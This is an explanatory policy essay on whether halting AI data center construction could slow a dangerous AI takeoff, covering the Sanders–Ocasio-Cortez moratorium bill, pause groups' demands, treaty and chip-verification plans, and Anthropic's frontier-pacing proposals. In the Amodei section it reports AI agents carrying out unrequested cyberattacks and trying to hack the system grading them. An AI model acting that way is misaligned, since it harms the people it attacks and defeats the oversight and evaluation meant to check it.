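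The example assumes that every round has to wait for its own permits. But a company that expects to grow would apply for several rounds at once. AI could also write applications and answer objections in hours, which would shorten paperwork delays. It would do much less to shorten delays from hearings, elections, court calendars and seasonal wildlife surveys.

People who want to keep the brake also worry that nobody could restore it in time. Congress usually takes years to pass a major law, and agencies would then have to hire staff to enforce it. A takeoff might be over before then. By that point AI companies would have more money to spend on lobbying, and military leaders would have stronger reasons to want the growth. Faster permitting is also hard to reverse because a legislature that later tightens the rules will seldom tear down what companies have already built.

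But the government could also remove the brake quickly in an emergency. A president who wanted to win an AI takeoff could try to override reviews and zoning with the Defense Production Act, as the Institute for Progress has suggested, just when the delays mattered most. Opponents would sue, and the outcome would depend on how fast the courts moved. Reviews and zoning also restrain only people and companies that obey the law, so they would not restrain an AI system that humans had lost control of.

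Nuclear power is a precedent for a lasting pause in construction. *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece by Alex Pfeiffer, a former White House official under President Trump, describes it as a warning. American utilities ordered more than 40 reactors in 1974, but after 1978 they ordered none for three decades. Suppliers and skilled workers moved on, and when the country tried again at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the project ran years late and billions of dollars over budget.

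Someone who fears AI could find the same history encouraging, since it shows that a country can stop building a powerful technology and not resume. But the comparison with AI is imperfect on either reading. Slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates also hurt nuclear power, and neither has yet discouraged AI companies much. China also kept building reactors, and Pfeiffer counts 61 in operation there and 39 under construction.

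### Whether AI can improve without new buildings

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer calculations, so AI can improve on the chips that companies already own. Even PauseAI (2024) expects better chips and algorithms to cut the cost of training until someone could build a model that might be superintelligent (far more capable than people) for a few thousand dollars. Halting construction would not stop algorithms from improving, and companies short of chips would have more reason to improve them.

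The objection becomes more serious if AI systems do the research. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then make the software more efficient still. In a simple model where AI does all the research, the total research done so far, R, grows at a rate of C × R^r, where C is the available compute and r is the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever R doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, even with a fixed stock of chips. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, and companies need more chips to keep up the pace.

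In both cases, halving the number of chips doubles the time needed to reach any given level of software, because C multiplies the whole expression. If r is above 1, a construction halt could slow runaway progress but could not prevent it.

Supporters of the brake can add that AI research needs chips as well as thinking, because a researcher with a new idea usually has to train some models to find out if it works. Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can replace each other only in part. If L is research labor and K is the compute for experiments, both equal to 1 at the start, research output is (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ measures how well one input replaces the other. If ρ is −1 and compute stays fixed, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would only double the output, because they would spend their time waiting for chips. If ρ is −0.2, the limit is a 32-fold increase.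 If ρ is 0, there is no limit.

The case for the brake depends heavily on the value of ρ at the frontier, which is uncertain. With a limit of two, the supply of new data centers would determine how fast AI research could go, and a county that blocked one would slow it. With a limit of 32, AI might improve enormously on existing chips before the shortage mattered. Slow construction would then take effect only in the later, industrial part of the takeoff, when the most dangerous systems might already exist. AI companies' heavy spending on chips is some evidence that they do not expect software alone to be enough, though they also need the chips to serve customers.

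One advantage of a construction ban over a pause on training is that it reduces compute overhang, at least in the country that adopts it. Compute overhang is the buildup of computing capacity during a pause, which allows a sudden jump afterwards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, opposed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause. In a book passage reproduced in *williamkiely's Shortform* on LessWrong, he imagined a ten-year moratorium on AI during which chips and data centers kept improving. When it ended, a teenager in a garage would have the power of a data center. A reply to *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* pointed out that overhang could still arise in reverse under a construction ban, because researchers would keep improving their methods and then apply them to a sudden wave of new compute when the ban ended.

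### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

In March 2026, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to impose a moratorium on AI data centers, the best-known proposal for a deliberate halt. The bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to an Associated Press report published by PBS News, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Its terms still show what a national halt could look like and how far its sponsors had AI risk in mind.

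Sanders had given his reasons a month earlier, after Denver announced its own moratorium. In his Senate office's *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, he agreed with local officials about land, water and electricity costs but said he had other reasons too. He said that AI would probably destroy tens of millions of jobs, and that experts feared it "could soon become smarter than humans and escape human control". The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* also emphasizes the dangers of AI. Nearly all of its 16 findings are warnings about AI or calls to regulate or pause it, and only one describes a data center. The findings include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, and the 2023 letter's question about whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization".

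The bill covers sites that develop or run AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also covers any site that can use more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling for its hardware or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack, about the peak draw of 28 Nvidia H100 chips. Press accounts usually mention only the 20 megawatts, but the "at scale" test has no minimum size. Asterisk objected that ordinary cloud data centers have the same technical features, and put AI at about a quarter of all data center work in 2025.

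From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building such a site, or upgrade an existing one. The bill counts server racks as part of a data center but does not define an upgrade, so it might prevent companies from replacing old chips with new ones. If courts read it this way, it would answer part of the objection that companies could get more out of the sites they have.

Congress would have to meet three groups of conditions to end the moratorium. The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before release to ensure that they do not threaten workers, civil rights or "the future of humanity". Laws would have to prevent job losses from AI and share AI companies' wealth with the public. New data centers would have to create union jobs without government subsidies, higher electricity bills or environmental harm, and affected communities could reject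 them. The moratorium has no expiry date, so Congress would also have to end it expressly.

These conditions are very hard to meet. Congress could agree on how to test AI models but not on how to share the companies' wealth, and the halt would continue. Supporters may like this because it would give the industry a strong reason to help pass safety laws. A critic would expect the industry to spend its money on repeal instead. Either way, the local veto would outlast the halt, so the bill would turn some of today's accidental obstacles to construction into a permanent national rule.

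For someone mainly worried about loss of control, the safety condition has a gap. It requires approval before a company releases a product, so it would not cover a company that trained a dangerous model and used it only for its own research. The construction halt would slow such a company, but the law that ended the halt might not restrict it any further.

The bill would also ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. No country is likely to have such laws on the first day, so the ban would at first be nearly total and include close allies. Sanders's Senate office says the ban is meant to prevent a race to be the first country to "build an AI that destroys the planet". It would also make it harder for an American company to move a blocked cluster to the Gulf, though it would not stop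 Chinese companies from using Chinese chips.

A less noticed part of the bill would require the Energy Department to publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's energy and water use, emissions, noise, finances and jobs. The department could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections. An agency checking whether companies were obeying a limit on training would need similar powers, along with information on chips and training runs that the bill does not require.

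Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors. Her announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), lists almost the same conditions as the March announcement, but its safety condition replaces "the future of humanity" with "long-term economic and social stability". By August, Sanders instead wanted to go further and halt AI technology itself. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff declined to comment on that idea, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

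### Whether people who fear extinction should support a moratorium

Some critics think people who say AI could kill everyone should support a halt even if they dislike the details. Jeff Hauser (2026) made a version of this argument in *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, published in the progressive magazine The American Prospect. He wrote that in a crisis, people stop demanding precision and accept solutions to the main problem almost regardless of side effects. For example, chemotherapy harms white blood cells, hair and muscle; the Russians burned their own food supplies in 1812 to starve Napoleon's army; and firefighters knock down parts of a building to contain a fire. Hauser concluded that if AI safety advocates believe their own warnings, they should accept some sacrifices from their preferred policies.

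Applied to a moratorium, the argument is strong against people who object mainly to the cost, because higher cloud prices or a few lost construction jobs are small next to a serious chance of extinction. People who think AI companies should slow down but oppose a halt because it would hurt economic growth need to explain what they would give up instead.

The argument is weaker against people who doubt that a moratorium would work. Hauser's comparisons do not settle that disagreement, which is about a moratorium's effects rather than the size of the danger. Doctors accept the harm of chemotherapy because it kills cancer cells, and a firebreak is useful only if the fire cannot go around it. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* argues that even a full year's freeze might delay frontier AI by only a few months. It also raises the concern that the public will link AI safety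 with bad arguments about water and with left-wing politics, which would make a treaty against superintelligence harder to get.

A similar dispute took place on LessWrong in the discussion of *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety*. One participant wrote that someone who says AI might kill everyone but opposes a data center moratorium has taken a confusing position. Another said that plenty of policies lie between banning data centers and cheering on the leading companies. The first point is mostly about persuasion. Ordinary people expect anyone who warns of a deadly danger to want it stopped, and they suspect a sales pitch if they hear anything more complicated. The second point is logically correct, since a person can oppose a moratorium and still believe the danger is real.

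A safety advocate can also take a middle position, tolerating parts of a moratorium in return for some influence over its text. For example, if a county commissioner were drafting a local ban because of water and power, the advocate might ask her to add a clause forbidding companies to offer untested AI models in the county. A court or the state might well strike the clause down, but residents and companies would have to discuss what an untested model is. A reader who replied to Asterisk's critique similarly defended Sanders's bill as a message that introduces people worried about jobs or the environment to the larger dangers of AI. This approach may not help safety. Masley, a blogger who fears advanced AI but disputes many environmental claims about data centers, doubts that the backlash alone will help safety.

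### What pause groups ask for

The groups best known for wanting to stop frontier AI have mostly asked for limits on training, and the documents discussed here do not ask governments to block new data centers. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI asks for a pause on training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until their developers can guarantee safety. A model falls into this category if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if it took more than 10^25 calculations to train, or if its developers expect it to exceed GPT-4's abilities. PauseAI thinks the United States should begin on its own, but that a lasting pause needs a treaty, with an international agency to approve large training runs.

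PauseAI lists data center inspections among the ways to catch forbidden training, along with energy monitoring, chip tracking and rewards for whistleblowers. Its list of other measures that would slow AI includes legal liability for developers and a ban on training with copyrighted material, but not a halt to construction. For the longer term, PauseAI suggests limits on hardware advances and on publishing new training methods. The publishing limits would address software improvements, which a building ban would not.

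Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, he described a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, enforce bans on large-scale training and restrict research. He compared it to the nuclear arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which let each side check that the other had given up its weapons. He gave the decommissioning of a data center as an example of a promise that a country would want to verify. His plan goes further than a construction ban because it could close existing data centers and also applies to rival countries. He admits that verification is difficult, especially telling harmless AI work from dangerous work.

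The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, reported on Sanders's bill in its newsletter without endorsing or opposing it. The issue, *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?*, gave the sponsors' reasons as existential risk, environmental damage and electricity costs. The institute's own demands are about AI itself. Its September 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and Sanders's bill quotes that wording in its findings. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) objects to a "race to replace" people in jobs and decisions and to the concentration of power in unaccountable institutions.

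Others have done more to promote a national moratorium, mostly for different reasons. The environmental group Food & Water Watch called for one in October 2025. Mitch Jones, one of its managing directors, recalled that most people dismissed the idea out of hand (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In December the group led a letter to Congress from more than 200 organizations, which cited electricity bills and the climate crisis (*Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). Sanders was the first lawmaker to back the demand, and he added the argument about losing control of AI.

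The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, wants a temporary national halt on new data centers so that states, local governments and utility regulators can pass their own rules. *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* bases the case on electricity bills and on developers who escape local opposition by moving a short distance. After pushback in Memphis, one project moved across the state line, where the same people would still breathe its pollution. AI Now also wants any federal law to forbid agencies from overriding local land, water and utility reviews. This would protect legal obstacles to construction more firmly than anything in the PauseAI or MIRI proposals, though AI Now's stated reasons have nothing to do with an AI takeoff.

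The difference matters when deciding whether to end a moratorium. AI Now's objections would be met if data centers paid for their own power, stopped polluting and followed strong local rules. Companies could then train models of any size, which PauseAI would still want to stop. But the two sets of demands have begun to appear together. In October 2026, a partner organization of Food & Water Watch urged Democrats in Common Dreams to support both a data center moratorium and a ban on superintelligence (*Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*). Its case against data centers was still about electricity prices, water and air.

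## The case for building capacity and limiting the models instead

Some people who fear advanced AI want governments to limit it without stopping construction. A data center can run hospital software or train a model that could help someone make a weapon, and a county board cannot tell which from a site plan. On this view, governments should regulate the models, the companies that train them and the chips they use, while zoning boards continue to decide about noise and water.

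Leahy and Alfour make this case in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for ControlAI, a group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. They distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", such as compute and the AI models already in use. They think a country should ban superintelligence at home even if no other country does, because nobody could control it. But the precursors also serve science, business and the armed forces, so they argue that a country that gave them up on its own would weaken itself while its rivals carried on.

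Leahy and Alfour also expect companies to get around a construction ban by improving their algorithms or building abroad. To show what better algorithms can do, they cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that may have cost about $43,000 to train. An equivalent model now costs about $73. Some of that saving came from better chips, and repeating old work is easier than doing something for the first time, so the example is weak evidence of how much a company could improve on the most advanced models with a fixed stock of chips.

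Opponents of construction bans disagree about what a ban would do. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, calls a pause "bad policy and worse politics" and predicts that a ban on data centers would crash the AI market and halt the progress it drives, which is roughly what the ban's supporters hope for. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* predicts a delay of a few months.

### Rules for models, companies and chips

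Governments could require tests before a model is released or cap what models can do. They could give outside auditors access to AI companies, or make the companies pay for harm they cause. They could also control who buys chips and monitor what the chips run.

Requiring longer testing before public release would not slow the growth of AI capabilities, because a company can keep improving a model in private while it delays the release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* separates such rules from limits on inputs, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research, which would slow that growth.

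In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would regulate companies but not construction. Its main safety provision, described in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, would require every frontier developer to hire an independent auditor licensed by a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The auditor would check whether the company followed its own safety plan and whether the plan was good enough to prevent a catastrophe. The draft did not require companies to follow the auditors' recommendations, though an aide to Trahan said the final bill would.

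In exchange, the bill would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, while still allowing state laws on their deployment. States would probably still control building permits, and might use them more if they couldn't regulate development. Transformer doubted that the bill would advance, because House Democrats had signaled strong opposition and Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical.

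### Anthropic asks for more power and a slower frontier

Anthropic has asked for both faster construction and the option to slow AI development. In a July 2025 report, it urged the government to lease federal land, speed up approvals and help the industry reach 50 gigawatts by 2028. In June 2026, it said governments and companies should have the option to slow or pause work on frontier AI, Transformer reported. It was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, though it conceded this had not yet happened.

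Having the option to slow down doesn't commit anyone to using it. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post hostile to Anthropic, the company's June pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. The open letter that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed that summer likewise asked for "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

By September, Anthropic's chief executive was arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents had also tried to hack the system that graded them.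 Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and none of the steps limits construction. He also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

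Elon Musk endorsed the plan but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding capabilities back without slowing research would not count as pacing under ChinaTalk's distinction.

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. It would also start training its next model at least six weeks late, in January. He proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according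 to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85. For the sake of argument, he assumes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would then add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra "year or two" that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. These delays are upper limits, because a company could keep improving its next model during each wait with the help of the previous one.

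The requests for power and for pacing are compatible. Power plants and data centers determine how much computing a country can do, while pacing restricts which computations companies run and when. During a 90-day wait, a company could keep its chips busy with customers' work and safety tests. Amodei also counts on the American lead to make pacing feasible, and a large stock of American compute helps maintain that lead.

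Anthropic's estimate of 50 gigawatts assumed a pace of AI development that the company now wants to slow. The training portion, 20 to 25 gigawatts, assumed that four or five companies would each need 5 gigawatts in 2028. If a slowdown delayed that schedule by a year, each would need only the 2 gigawatts forecast for 2027, or 8 to 10 in all. With the same allowance for inference, the total would fall from 40–50 gigawatts to about 28–35. Anthropic could answer that the chips would find other uses, or that a slowdown need not mean smaller training runs. Either would be a new argument for the 50 gigawatts, because the 2025 report derived that figure from the growth of training.

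Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to be worth studying for the risks that concern him, and the events that changed his mind happened after the 2025 report.

### Plan A and where the chips would go

Plan A, published in July 2026, treats construction and limits as parts of one agreement. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes the years up to 2040, assuming that the United States makes only good decisions and other countries behave as they normally would. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of it, summarizes it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

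In the scenario, the United States and China distrust each other and agree on rules that neither can secretly break. They start with the supply of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The two governments tell these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and each sends inspectors to check.

They then find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and the countries can trace many of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of all the chips. Finally, they move all the chips to licensed data centers called "whitesites", which the other country's auditors may inspect. Equipment that shows what the chips are doing would take one or two years to develop. If China hid the remaining 1.5 percent and used them to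 train a dangerous model, the forecasters calculate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Once each government can see what the other is training, they set a common ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. Companies may train and sell models below the ceiling. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising it at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and AIs of that level work on making stronger ones safe. Astral Codex Ten also explains why the plan does not just stop AI for fifty years: arms control treaties tend to collapse, hidden chips become more dangerous with time, and better technology would eventually let someone train a dangerous model on an ordinary university's equipment.

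Plan A would require companies to put AI chips in sites with monitoring equipment, tight security and access for foreign inspectors, instead of wherever they found land and power. Inspectors can watch a few very large sites more easily than thousands of small ones, so the plan probably favors concentration, as the Institute for Progress's Special Compute Zones do. But the Institute wants to keep China's agents out of its zones, while a Plan A whitesite has to admit China's auditors. A site built now for maximum secrecy might need changes before it could join the plan.

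The plan also implies a great deal of building, so it offers little to someone who wants permanently less AI industry. Citizens receive a yearly dividend tied to compute, which rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035 as compute production grows. The economy grows by double-digit and even triple-digit percentages a year. Other countries get data centers on their territory in return for following the rules. Most AI-driven industry goes into special economic zones that all parties monitor, which keeps the biggest factories away from people's homes.

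What Plan A implies for construction before a deal exists is less clear. Astral Codex Ten says one reason for China to sign is that it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. By that logic, American construction now makes China more likely to sign, but it also makes a tie less attractive to Washington. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump has already refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one.

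### A treaty instead of a construction ban

*Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI*, posted on LessWrong in March 2026, accepts that AI poses a danger of extinction but argues that a halt in one country would not address it because China would continue. The author would rather have powerful AI come from a country with a free press and companies that employ alignment researchers (people who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend). The author also asks what Sanders would do with the time he gained, and instead proposes a treaty against superintelligence, under which international inspectors would monitor the compute in data centers much as nuclear inspectors monitor reactors and fuel.

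In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would halt dangerous AI advances but let hospitals and offices, for example, keep using current models. Leahy and Alfour add that the obligations should begin only once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to move first and hope others follow.

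A treaty of this kind would probably restrict construction too. Leahy and Alfour suggest export controls against countries that build data centers above a certain size, and sanctions on those that automate too much of their economy. They object to one country limiting its data centers alone. A supporter of Sanders's bill could answer that it also presses other countries to act, since it would deny American AI hardware to any country without comparable laws. But the bill would halt American construction immediately, whatever other countries did.

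The problem with relying on a treaty is that nobody knows how to get one. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the case for being able to slow AI is strong in principle and that the hard questions are about feasibility, especially between countries. Its author is more hopeful about domestic rules, though still fairly pessimistic. Someone who thinks a treaty is many years away could support a building ban as a first step, with further bans to follow as governments learn what else they need to restrict. Even the LessWrong critic allows that a moratorium of six to twelve months might turn out well if it delayed the most important decisions until a more competent administration took office after the 2028 election. But the critic would prefer that the bill make a pause a respectable idea and then fail to pass.

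### Oversight of the buildings and control of the industry

Critics of moratoriums who care less about extinction also call for oversight, but of a different kind. Brookings is concerned with the people who live near data centers. It wants companies to report on their operations or accept audits, and to sign agreements that benefit the community. It also wants binding rules to protect other customers' electricity bills, because current protections are mainly voluntary pledges by companies. Researchers' estimates of the environmental effects vary greatly because companies keep the data private.

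Brookings's proposals would make it easier for residents to bargain over a data center or reject it, but they would reveal nothing about the models a company trains there. Anyone who mainly fears loss of control would need separate rules for the models, and the proposals would do little to help or hinder those rules.

Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* argues from the left that blocking data centers is a tempting shortcut. The moratoriums rely on familiar tools of neighborhood opposition, such as red tape, and the article calls them a strategic blunder that would probably concentrate wealth further. A halt could do this by making existing data centers, many of which belong to the largest technology companies, scarcer and more valuable. Jacobin instead favors democratic control over how AI develops. Sanders's bill has a related aim, since Congress would have to share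 the industry's wealth with the public before construction could resume, but he and Jacobin disagree about whether a building ban is a good way to achieve it.

### Whether money already spent would defeat later limits

People who favor slowing construction object that a country that builds first may never limit the models, because the owners of expensive new chips will fight any rule that could idle those chips. By the Institute for Progress's figures, a 5-gigawatt cluster would hold about 7 million chips costing about $80 billion a year, so idling it for 90 days would waste about $20 billion.

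Amodei has described this problem himself, calling the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap" in an earlier essay, according to Quartz. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, has donated to Leading the Future, a political fund that favors faster AI development. The lobby would also include groups outside the AI industry. Labor unions helped defeat bills to restrict data centers in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania, according to Transformer.

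Supporters of building first can reply that the same lobby would oppose a construction ban. A fight is unavoidable either way, but its timing matters because a company that has not yet bought 7 million chips has less to protect.

A better reply is that limits on models need not leave chips idle. Under Plan A's ceiling, companies could still sell the use of any permitted model, so they would avoid the $20 billion loss. Data center owners might welcome a rule that kept their chips valuable for longer. But this reply is weaker if most of the profit goes to whoever has the best model, because each company would then want the ceiling raised as soon as it was ready to exceed it. A quick fix would be a ceiling that binds all companies equally, which would require a law.

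### Whether voluntary limits last

No such law exists yet, and Anthropic's limits on itself depend on its own judgment. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. In a companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objects to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them, but no such threat backs evaluators whom a company invites in.

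Anthropic seems to have scaled back its first commitment already. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but writes that neither has given them the full access an employee has. Companies have trade secrets to protect, and full access turned out to be costly and inconvenient.

Outsiders also cannot check the six-week delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date. Tech Trenches found that the company had told investors in October about a delay of "more than a month", a month before Amodei presented it as part of his safety plan. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

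Amodei accepts much of this criticism. He wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely, and he wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, according to thezvi. He also thinks companies that obey the law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. On this view, the voluntary steps test rules that Congress should make binding.

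A law could still be weak. thezvi expects that a company could satisfy an auditor with a risk report that reveals little, and notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another as its own policy. He also asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Amodei's objection that authoritarian states would get ahead would not apply to such a pause, so his remaining reasons to oppose it would be his hopes for AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely.

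## How the abundance movement divides over AI

A law that limited AI models while letting construction continue would need supporters who favor building. The abundance movement seems an obvious place to find them, but it has no agreed position on AI. Some members want the country to build more data centers, others want them only on strict terms, and a few would rather not discuss the subject.

Marshall Kosloff, who emceed the movement's 2025 conference, recalled that when someone asked him for the abundance line on AI, he answered, "We want nothing to do with that." But the conference had about as many sessions on AI as on housing, according to The New Republic. The speakers included Dean Ball, the author of President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Nvidia's director of infrastructure policy. Another group in the movement, the Abundance Institute, encouraged the White House to override all state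 regulation of AI by executive order. That would speed up AI companies and remove some of the limits on them, which differs sharply from building capacity while restricting the models.

In a November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, a conference producer names four goals for the movement that will require a large change in public attitudes: ending the housing crisis, quadrupling the energy supply, reforming civic institutions and, half in jest, "constructing the Machine God", meaning superintelligent AI. The essay also lists five arguments that the movement has yet to settle, starting with who will do the organizing. It says YIMBYs have built a real public following and renewable and nuclear power have smaller ones, but it mentions none for data centers.

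Polling suggests that local support for data centers would be hard to build. In a Marquette Law School survey cited in Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, 71 percent of voters said the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits, and 65 percent said AI is bad for society. Apartments also face opposition, but their future tenants will turn up at hearings to support them, while most people who would use a data center live somewhere else.

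### What the movement's writers think of AI

James Pethokoukis, an economics writer at the American Enterprise Institute, sorts people into "Up Wing", who favor growth and new technology, and "Down Wing", who distrust them. In *AI frontier models as America's new frontier* (2026), he grants that most people who dislike a nearby data center are thinking about power, land and water. But he believes that professional activists see data centers as "a convenient vector to attack the AI Revolution", and he writes that the people who once warned that climate change would end humanity now say the same of AI.

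Pethokoukis is right that some activists want to stop AI and see blocking data centers as the way to do it. But the most prominent of them, such as Senator Sanders, say so openly, and other campaigners for a national halt care mainly about electricity bills and pollution. Their motives also have no bearing on whether the danger is real. Pethokoukis writes that AI might turn out to be as powerful as its most enthusiastic backers expect, the same possibility that alarms people who fear it.

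Ezra Klein takes the danger more seriously. In a March 2023 column in the *New York Times*, he wrote that society must either adapt to AI much faster or make an enforceable decision to slow it down. In the opening pages of *Abundance*, by contrast, he and Derek Thompson imagine a future in which everyone shares the wealth that AI creates. According to an AI-written summary in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI [Ezra Klein]* (2026), Klein argued in a May 2026 column that the AI debate is almost entirely about preventing harm and neglects how AI could benefit the public, which would require deliberate investment in data, financing and compute. This is an argument for building some computing capacity for public purposes, and someone could accept it while opposing fast-tracking OpenAI's next cluster.

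Thompson's recent writing is more about economics. In 2026 he explained why he had stopped thinking of AI as a financial bubble. He now compares it to the early days of electricity, when builders struggled to keep up with demand and created "enormous financial and political headaches". The comparison favors those who want to build, but it doesn't help with the question that divides AI safety advocates, because people in 1910 didn't worry that the power grid would escape human control.

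Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, thinks that limits on the physical resources AI can use would be good in the long run, but that bans now would badly damage the economy. His long-run view resembles the case for keeping legal friction to slow an AI takeoff, and it raises the same doubt about whether Congress could act in time.

The writers also disagree about how much political trouble to expect. Matthew Yglesias, a longtime campaigner against restrictive zoning, reported that several AI executives had told him privately that they expect anti-AI populism to be a major issue in the 2028 election, but he is "pretty skeptical". If he is right, a politician who favors abundance can support data centers with little political risk, though the governor of Pennsylvania seems to have judged the risk to be greater.

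### Pennsylvania's standards

Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, had made faster permits a theme of his time in office, and in 2025 he welcomed Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion on data centers in the state. In February 2026 he announced the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) standards, a set of conditions for data centers. The state House voted 134–68 in June to make them law, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026), but the Republican-controlled Senate did not act. On August 18 Shapiro imposed the standards himself through *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026).

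The standards require developers to secure enough power for their full peak demand and pay all the grid costs their project causes. Developers must also buy a growing share of clean energy produced in Pennsylvania, starting at 10 percent and rising to 32 percent by 2035, according to the National Law Review's *Pennsylvania Tightens Permitting Rules for Large Data Centers*. The standards also cover water recycling, backup generators, local hiring and community benefit agreements, but not what a company may train or run in the building.

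The order applies to data centers with a peak demand above 25 megawatts, half of New York's threshold, and creates two routes to a state environmental permit. If a developer signs a binding agreement to meet the standards, the state can review its applications as they arrive, but will not issue a permit until local governments have approved the project. If a developer refuses, the state will not start its review until the developer has every local approval and any water authorizations it needs, and will not issue any permits until it has reviewed all the applications.

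If local approval takes twelve months and state review takes nine, a developer who signs could finish both in about twelve months, because the reviews overlap. A developer who refuses would need at least 21. The gap could be smaller in practice, because the state's guaranteed deadlines start only after local approval, even for developers who sign. The department could therefore leave an application untouched for a year without missing a deadline.

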